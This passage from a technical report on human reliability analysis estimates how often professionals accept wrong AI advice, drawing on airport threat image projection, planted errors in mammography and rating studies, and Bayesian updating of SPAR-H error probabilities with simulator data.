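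These failures are genuine, but they don't include the model's high-confidence mistakes. People may accept those more readily, particularly if the display shows the confidence level. The value of a measured on doubtful cases could therefore be too low for the failures that matter most.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airport security has the same shortage of data, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage during normal work. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these inserted pictures, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

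The system chose about 2.9% of the bag images and projected a stored picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into each one at a random position. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned immediately whether it was a projected image. If it was, the screener examined the same bag again without the projected item. If not, staff inspected the bag. The system recorded an error when a screener missed a projected item.

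| Test | Share of threats missed |
|---|---|
| TIP at a large European airport | 11.7% |
| The same, estimated without badly aligned items | 12.8% |
| Covert tests with real objects at Buser and colleagues' airport | 21% |

The figures in the first two rows come from *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). Some projected items look artificial, such as a bomb that lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray or seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In an experiment with 83 screeners, odd angles made threats easier to detect, while impossible positions had no clear effect. The researchers estimate that about one image in six looks artificial, but Buser and colleagues cite the same earlier work for a figure of one in three.

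In the covert tests, auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners missed more of these than of the fictional ones. Artificial-looking images may explain part of the difference, but Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that removing the alignment problem would raise the TIP miss rate by only about one percentage point. The 21% also depends on the mix of tests the auditors chose, because the odds of passing a covert test at the third level of complexity were about an eighth of those at the first.

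It is also unclear how well TIP scores predict whether a screener will find real threats. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1,190 covert tests and found that the odds of passing rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in the TIP hit rate. They consider TIP useful for comparing screeners or periods, but warn that someone who finds 90% of the fictional threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. This seriously limits TIP's use in risk analysis, where an HEP has to be right in absolute terms.

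The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from screeners having seen the same pictures before.

The large number of insertions makes small effects detectable. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster. Detecting a fall from 88% to 86% takes about 4,400 inserted threats in each period, and the airport in Buser and colleagues' study averaged about 5,700 a week.

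Measuring individuals still takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated that each screener needed an average of 214 insertions per half-year before 80% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If an employer planted one wrong recommendation in every 100 decisions, reaching 214 would take 21,400 decisions per person.

The X-ray machines in this study had no automatic explosive detection, so the misses are unaided errors and cannot be used to estimate a. A machine with such detection could project a threat image and suppress the alarm to measure how often screeners accept a missed warning. It could also raise an alarm on a harmless bag to measure how often they accept a false flag.

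### Planting wrong advice at work

The mammography study shows how a hospital could do something similar. Evans and colleagues gave the 100 test cases fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to submit a final report of an abnormality. Nobody reported recognising one beforehand. The researchers found the cases difficult to prepare, but think hospitals could routinely use test cases like these for quality control.

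The images included marks from computer-aided detection, but the study reports a single miss rate for all 50 cancers. Separate rates for marked and unmarked cancers would have provided estimates of r and a under normal working conditions. The absolute rates would still not have applied to cancers in general, because radiologists had already missed some of the test cases once.

Fictitious patients can't be harmed, but reading their images takes time away from real patients. A hospital can instead show doctors wrong advice on a real case and block the decision before it takes effect, much as Anthropic, in a test of its coding agent, presented dangerous commands that never ran. Using real cases requires a very reliable safeguard. If a hospital plants 300 wrong recommendations, doctors accept 40% of them, and the safeguard fails to block one in 1,000 accepted errors, there is about an 11% chance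 that at least one error reaches a patient. The hospital would also have to correct the advice quickly enough to avoid delaying treatment.

The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A test with only the smallest errors would therefore make the experts seem much less careful than a test with only the largest.

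The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they objected to the AI's. Counting every unchallenged error as an acceptance would give a = 0.56, but many of the experts who did not object may not have followed the AI either. Anyone planting errors needs to record both the person's final decision and their opinion of the advice.

Staff who know about planted errors may behave differently. Airport screeners know that TIP monitors them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The radiologists had all given written consent, but each saw only about eight test cases in nine months, so they had little reason to expect one on a given day. A hospital that planted errors every week would probably make its staff more alert, and the measured a would then be valid only while the programme continued.

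Feedback can also create a new kind of error. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no fictional threat. People who work with planted AI errors could similarly dismiss a real fault as another test and not report it. Giving no feedback avoids this but leaves people unaware that they accepted bad advice, and they might reasonably object when they find out.

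### One surprise each, pooled records and near misses

Researchers can avoid the effect of repeated failures by giving each participant only one. Anthropic did this in its test of dangerous commands, which had enough testers to estimate a at between about 0.84 and 0.88 (95% interval). Each person then supplies only one observation of a, so a study comparing two displays would need about 39 people per display for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an a of 0.5 and one of 0.8. Recruiting that many people is feasible online but hard with reactor crews, of which Halden had fourteen for its first study.

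The design also saves less work than it seems to. If 30 people each make 1,000 decisions before their one advice failure, the study still needs 30,000 decisions. Researchers can shorten the run of reliable advice, but the experiments on single failures suggest that people will then notice the failure more often.

Pooling records from several workplaces supplies more failures without changing the failure rate. If 0.1% of the advice is wrong, twenty hospitals with 1,500 decisions each would supply about 30 failures. If a averages 0.40 and has a standard deviation of 0.15 between hospitals, that variation barely affects the precision of the average, but an individual hospital's value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The hospitals would also need to use the same software version and the same definition of a failure, because otherwise the pooled rate may not describe any of them.

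Because near misses are more common than accidents, an analyst might count them instead. These could be wrong recommendations that a person accepted but a colleague caught in time, or minor errors that could do no harm. The first kind still counts towards *a* if the records also include the wrong recommendations that people rejected. Minor errors are a less reliable proxy. In *EduPanel*, experts failed to object to 71% of the two-point errors and 45% of the four-point ones, so extrapolating from small mistakes would have overstated how often large ones went unchallenged. In other tasks the bias could go the other way, for example if the worst failures are also the hardest to recognise.

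### Mixing bad advice with good

Bye suggests making failures common on purpose. He asks whether language models' tendency to make things up could be used to give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they stay active instead of watching. He calls this a "wild idea" and says it may be too wild. People in the 1993 monitoring experiment noticed more failures when reliability varied, which gives the idea limited support, but the experiment did not test deliberately bad advice.

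The idea would make *a* much easier to measure. If 5% of the advice were bad, it would take about 600 decisions to observe 30 failures. Frequent failures would also be part of the operators' normal work, so the result would apply to that control room, though not to one where the AI usually gave its best advice. Someone would still have to know which advice was bad, both to score the decisions and to prevent harm. Designers would know this if they wrote the bad advice themselves, but a language model's spontaneous mistakes would need checking. Operators might also learn to recognise the planted advice and remain just as likely to accept a genuine failure.

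Operators who receive bad advice all the time will probably reject more good advice as well. Suppose that 0.1% of the genuine advice is wrong, and that mixing in planted bad advice lowers a, the rate at which operators accept wrong advice, from 0.6 to 0.3 but raises r, the rate at which they reject right advice, from 0.01 to 0.03. Errors on genuine advice would then rise from about 1.1% to 3.0% of decisions. The trade would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation were at least about 67 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is conceivable in a reactor accident, but the calculation leaves out any harm from the planted advice itself.

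## Updating generic error estimates with sparse data

Twenty recorded responses to wrong advice are too few to give a precise estimate of *a*, the wrong-advice acceptance rate. A handbook value looks more precise but may describe a different task. Bayesian updating combines the two. The analyst expresses the handbook value as a probability distribution, the prior, then updates it with the recorded responses to get a new distribution, the posterior.

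### Three acceptances in twenty trials

The usual prior for an error probability is a beta distribution. Beta(α, β) covers all values from 0 to 1 and has a mean of α/(α + β). If people then make k errors in n independent trials, the posterior is

Beta(α + k, β + n − k).

This follows from multiplying the prior, which is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), by the probability of the data, which is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). The exponents add, so α and β act like errors and successes counted before the trials began, and the prior carries as much weight as α + β trials.

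Suppose the generic estimate is 0.01, the nominal SPAR-H value for diagnosis. Analysts often turn this number into a distribution using a constrained non-informative prior, which assumes as little as possible beyond the mean. For a mean of 0.01, the prior is about Beta(0.5, 49.5). If professionals then accept the AI's advice in 3 of 20 hypothetical trials where the advice is wrong, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 66.5), with a mean of 0.05 and a 90% interval from 0.016 to 0.099.

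The professionals accepted wrong advice at a rate of 0.15, so the prior has reduced the estimate by two thirds. That is a lot for a distribution called non-informative. Its 90% interval is indeed very wide, from 0.00004 to 0.04, but it is worth 50 trials, compared with 20 real ones:

(50 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.15)/70 = 0.05.

Those 50 trials come from setting α at 0.5 and choosing β so that the prior mean equals the generic estimate, not from observation. A lower generic estimate therefore gets more weight. If the analyst starts from 0.001, the SPAR-H value for actions, the prior is equivalent to 500 trials and the posterior mean is only 0.007.

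The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), carries as much weight as a single trial. It gives a mean of 3.5/21, or 0.17, and a 90% interval from 0.06 to 0.31. Analysts generally choose it when they have no generic estimate, but it is also the constrained non-informative prior for a mean of 0.5, which is SPAR-H's value for a diagnosis with a "missing/misleading" interface. Two analysts using the same method and the same 20 trials could therefore report 0.05 and 0.17 because only one of them counted wrong advice as a misleading interface.

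More data would bring them closer together. If people accepted 30 of 200 wrong recommendations, the estimates would be 0.12 and 0.15.

### Adding lay data at a discount

Data from lay people are easier to collect, but they may not transfer fully to professionals. A power prior gives such data less weight by raising their likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1. For error counts, this means multiplying both the errors and the trials by w. If lay participants accepted 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, a weight of 0.3 reduces this to 9 acceptances in 30 trials. Adding these to Beta(3.5, 66.5) gives Beta(12.5, 87.5), with a mean of 0.125.

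The table shows the posterior mean for other priors. Each prior has α = 0.5 and is updated with the same 3 acceptances in 20 professional trials.

| Generic estimate | Prior is worth | No lay data | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 trials | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 50 trials | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 5 trials | 0.140 | 0.186 | 0.227 | 0.268 |
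| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 1 trial | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.277 |

The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest. The prior matters most when the lay data have little weight. The lay data have the most effect when the generic estimate is low, because they then outweigh a prior worth many trials. Publishing only the 0.125 hides this sensitivity, so analysts should include a table like this one with the result.

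The analyst has to choose the weight by judgement. Comparing the two groups helps little, because 3 in 20 and 30 in 100 could easily come from the same underlying rate or from quite different ones. The weight controls how much the lay data count, but not the rate they pull the estimate towards. If lay people are known to accept wrong advice more often, the analyst should correct their rate before weighting it. In the tutoring experiment, tutors accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 0.87 times as often as online participants did. Applying that ratio reduces the 30 lay acceptances to 26 and the estimate from 0.125 to 0.113, a smaller change than most changes in the weight would cause.

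Discounting is also useful for professional data if the observations are not independent. For example, the 48 readings of throat biopsies, 19 of them misses, came from only eight pathologists and six slides. With the illustrative shares of variation from the section on reader studies, they carry about as much information as 17 independent readings. After the counts are reduced to match, the posterior mean is 0.11 with a prior based on the generic estimate of 0.01 and 0.40 with the Jeffreys prior, so the choice of prior changes the estimate almost fourfold even after a real study with professionals.

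### Updating SPAR-H with a few crews

Groth, Smith and Swiler (2014), in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, applied this kind of updating to an established HRA method. They took their priors from SPAR-H and their evidence from crews in the Halden simulator. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, later used the same data and list the counts:

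| SPAR-H ratings that differ from nominal | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Extra time, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 0 of 4 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 1 of 4 |
| The same ratings, second data set | 3 of 4 |
| Inadequate time, high stress, high complexity, poor procedures, poor work processes | 4 of 4 |
| Extra time | 0 of 3 |

How much data from four crews can change an estimate depends on the prior mean. If the prior mean is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the estimate rises to 0.39 when three of the four crews fail and falls to 0.06 when none do. If the prior mean is 0.001, three failures raise the estimate only to 0.007. The approach therefore works better for difficult tasks, for which SPAR-H already gives a high HEP, than for tasks that SPAR-H wrongly treats as easy.

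In *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014) see such updates as a way to test and refine a method's human error probabilities with small data sets. *Using Simulator Data to Facilitate Human Reliability Analysis* applies the technique outside the nuclear industry, updating constrained non-informative priors with simulator data on offshore emergencies.

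Analysts also have to decide how to treat data with no failures. According to Greco and colleagues, the developers of one set of Korean estimates added one imaginary failure to every category that had none, as a precaution. With a Jeffreys prior and 30 trials without a failure, this raises the mean error estimate from 0.016 to 0.048. A risk analyst may prefer the higher figure, but the imaginary failure accounts for two thirds of it.

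### When tasks and crews differ

The beta-binomial model assumes all the trials share one error probability. The two Halden data sets with identical ratings had one and three failures. This difference could be due to chance, or one task could have been harder in ways the ratings didn't capture.

Larger databases suggest that such differences are real. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, report that by July 2017 the NRC's database of operator training contained 26,153 results for 2,155 task elements. Crews performed unsatisfactorily in 209 cases, or 0.8%. If those failures had fallen at random, they would have affected roughly 200 elements, but they affected only 149, so some elements were probably harder than others. Groth and colleagues warn against using the 0.8% as a generic estimate, even with so many observations, because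 it mixes different contexts and the training may include some too often and others too rarely.

Greco and colleagues built a model that allows for these differences. It has three levels:

- Each version of a task, such as a particular scenario at a particular plant, has its own HEP.
- Each crew's HEP varies around the value for that version of the task.
- The crew then fails or succeeds with that probability.

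In these applications, task and crew variation both follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the human error probability (HEP) has a total variance of σ² = σ²(task) + σ²(crew). The data update the mean and the spread together. The result describes the range of HEPs that an analyst might find at the next plant, whereas the pooled beta-binomial model describes only uncertainty about the average.

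To test the model, Greco and colleagues generated artificial data from a known distribution of human error probabilities (HEPs). They measured the distribution's width with the error factor, which is the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th.

| Data | Model | Mean HEP | 90% interval | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 observations, 11 failures | Pooled | 0.055 | 0.032 to 0.083 | 1.6 |
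| | With variation | 0.052 | 0.003 to 0.14 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 observations, 58 failures | Pooled | 0.058 | 0.046 to 0.071 | 1.2 |
| | With variation | 0.058 | 0.011 to 0.14 | 3.6 |
| True distribution | | 0.055 | 0.025 to 0.10 | 2 |

Both models estimate the mean correctly. The pooled model's interval is already too narrow at 200 observations and narrows further with more data, even though crews and tasks differ as much as before. The model that allows for variation between crews and tasks gives an interval that is too wide, but it improves as data accumulate. Real data from Korean simulators showed the same contrast. For one type of task, with 40 errors in 830 observations, the error factor was 1.3 with pooling and 3.7 with variation.

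False precision does the most harm when an analyst uses the result as the prior for a particular plant. Greco and colleagues took the two distributions based on 200 observations and updated each with results from ten crews at one plant:

| Failures among ten crews | Mean, pooled prior | Mean, prior with variation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ten trials | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
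| 2 | 0.062 | 0.093 |

(For two failures, the paper prints a pooled mean of 0.058, but its formula gives 0.062.) The pooled prior carries as much weight as 209 trials, so results from the plant's own crews hardly change the estimate. The prior with variation allows for this plant being unlike the average, so two failures in ten trials nearly double the estimate. A hospital that wants to know how often its radiologists accept wrong advice has the same problem. Figures pooled from twenty other hospitals should give it a wide prior, however many cases they contain.

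The wider model needs more data. Greco and colleagues consider an error factor of about 5 good enough for practical work. If the analyst assumed almost nothing beforehand, reaching that took about 300 observations for HEPs near 0.05. For HEPs near 0.005, the error factor was still 6.1 after 1,000 observations. Below 0.001, the model would need more than 10,000, which they call impracticable. If the analyst already has roughly the right mean and spread, about 50 observations are enough for HEPs near 0.05, and about 200 for HEPs near 0.005.

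By that standard, the wrong-advice acceptance rate (*a*) is easier to estimate than most human error probabilities (HEPs), because people seem to accept wrong advice often. However, even 50 responses to wrong advice are difficult to collect. Estimating a right-advice rejection rate (*r*) of 0.03 would take several hundred responses to right advice, but ordinary use produces those quickly.

One weakness of the model is that each crew supplies only one success or failure on each task. Ten failures among 100 crews are equally likely whether every crew has an HEP of 0.10 or half have 0.05 and half have 0.15. Such data contain little information about how much crews differ, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions about it. In the test with 200 observations, adding prior information about the mean reduced the error factor from 6.4 to 5.4, and adding information about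 the spread reduced it to 3.4. Greco and colleagues suggest grouping crews by communication or decision-making style, so that several observations would inform each HEP. Recording who made each assisted decision would help, since the same person can respond to many pieces of advice.

### Is a handbook value the right place to start?

Part of the disagreement about priors is whether existing HRA values apply to AI at all. Skogstad and colleagues object that nobody set these values with AI in mind. They add that the problem is older than AI, since analysts have applied THERP's 1983 control-room numbers to other industries and newer technology. They think the traditional methods could carry over to AI too, but that analysts should ask whether using them is the best solution.

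Bye is less worried about HRA methods. He accepts that automation can create new ways to fail, but doubts that AI will add others. He argues that the person's role in relation to the technology matters, not how engineers have implemented it. Most modern HRA methods start from the person, so analysts can still use them to examine that role.

Bye defends the methods, while Skogstad and colleagues question the error probabilities, so the two positions can be reconciled. An analyst can use an existing method to find the points at which an operator might accept a wrong diagnosis without assigning that error a probability of 0.01.

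Another reason to refuse applies whether or not AI is new. SPAR-H's 0.01 is the chance of a wrong diagnosis under nominal conditions, whereas *a* is the chance of accepting advice that is already wrong. The handbook value is closer to *b*, the share of people who would make the machine's mistake unaided, though it may be too low even for *b*, since cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people. No handbook covers *s*, the share of the remaining people who switch to the wrong advice, so an analyst can keep the generic estimate for *b* and use a nearly flat prior for *s*. If *b* is 0.01, the earlier formula *a* = *b* + (1 − *b*)·*s* and the 3 acceptances in 20 give an estimate for *a* of about 0.17, close to the result with the Jeffreys prior.

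Another option is to build the prior from measured responses to wrong advice. The seven error rates in the summary table of the reader studies average 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A beta distribution with that mean and spread is about Beta(3.7, 3.5), which carries the weight of about seven trials. Updating it with the 3 acceptances in 20 lowers its mean to 0.25. This prior describes roughly the right quantity, but it comes from clinicians, and in most of the experiments the advice was wrong far more often than it would be at work. For a reactor crew, it is still more relevant than 0.01. The Halden and Korean data behind the updates described above contain no responses to an AI adviser, so they can't be used to choose between the two priors.

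### Detecting a conflict between prior and data

The formula gives a posterior even when the prior and the data conflict. In the worked case it gave 0.05, although the error rate was 0.01 in the handbook and 0.15 in the professionals' decisions.

Greco and colleagues suggest comparing the median before and after the update. In their simulations with 50 observations and HEPs near 0.05, the median typically moved by about a third or less when the prior was good, and rose by between 250% and 800% when the prior was ten times too low. In the worked case, the median rises from 0.0046 to 0.046, or about 900%, a clear sign that the prior and the data conflict. But the test is less reliable for a constrained non-informative prior, whose median is less than half its mean. If people made 2 errors in 200 trials, exactly matching the generic estimate of 0.01, the median would still rise by about 90%.

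A prior predictive check avoids this difficulty. It calculates how probable the observed result was according to the prior alone. With a beta prior, the probability of k errors in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k)/B(α, β),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes.

| Prior for *a* | Result | Probability under the prior |
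|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 49.5), generic estimate of 0.01 | 3 or more in 20 | 0.008 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 3 or more in 20 | 0.76 |
| Beta(3.7, 3.5), reader studies | 3 or fewer in 20 | 0.05 |

The result was very surprising under the generic estimate, which predicted fewer errors. It was somewhat surprising under the prior from the reader studies, which predicted more, so the hypothetical professionals would be unusually careful by clinical standards. The analyst should find out why the sources disagree before accepting any average of them. For example, the test errors may have been more convincing than real ones, or the handbook value may describe a different task.

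The check can't detect every bad prior. If the true rate were 0.0001, a generic estimate of 0.01 would be 100 times too high, but 20 trials would almost certainly produce no acceptances. That is also the most likely result if the rate is 0.01.

An analyst who is unsure whether the generic estimate applies can mix the generic prior with a second one, such as the Jeffreys prior. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.5. Observing 3 acceptances in 20 is about seven times as likely under the Jeffreys prior as under the generic one, so the probability of the Jeffreys prior rises to 0.88, and the combined estimate is 0.15. With no acceptances in 20, the generic prior would have become the more probable one, and the estimate would have been 0.009. The estimate also depends on the starting probabilities. If the generic prior starts at 0.9, 3 acceptances give an estimate of 0.10.

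The strongest check uses data that played no part in the estimate. Levine (*Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, 2025) built networks that link causes to human errors, took their probabilities from SACADA, expert knowledge and other sources, and compared some of the results with operating experience from German nuclear plants. An analyst with only 20 responses to wrong advice has too few to set any aside, but can write down a prediction for the next 20. The posterior based on the generic estimate gives about a 10% chance of 3 or more further acceptances. If that happens, the estimate rises only from 0.05 to 0.07, but the analyst has a second reason to doubt the prior.
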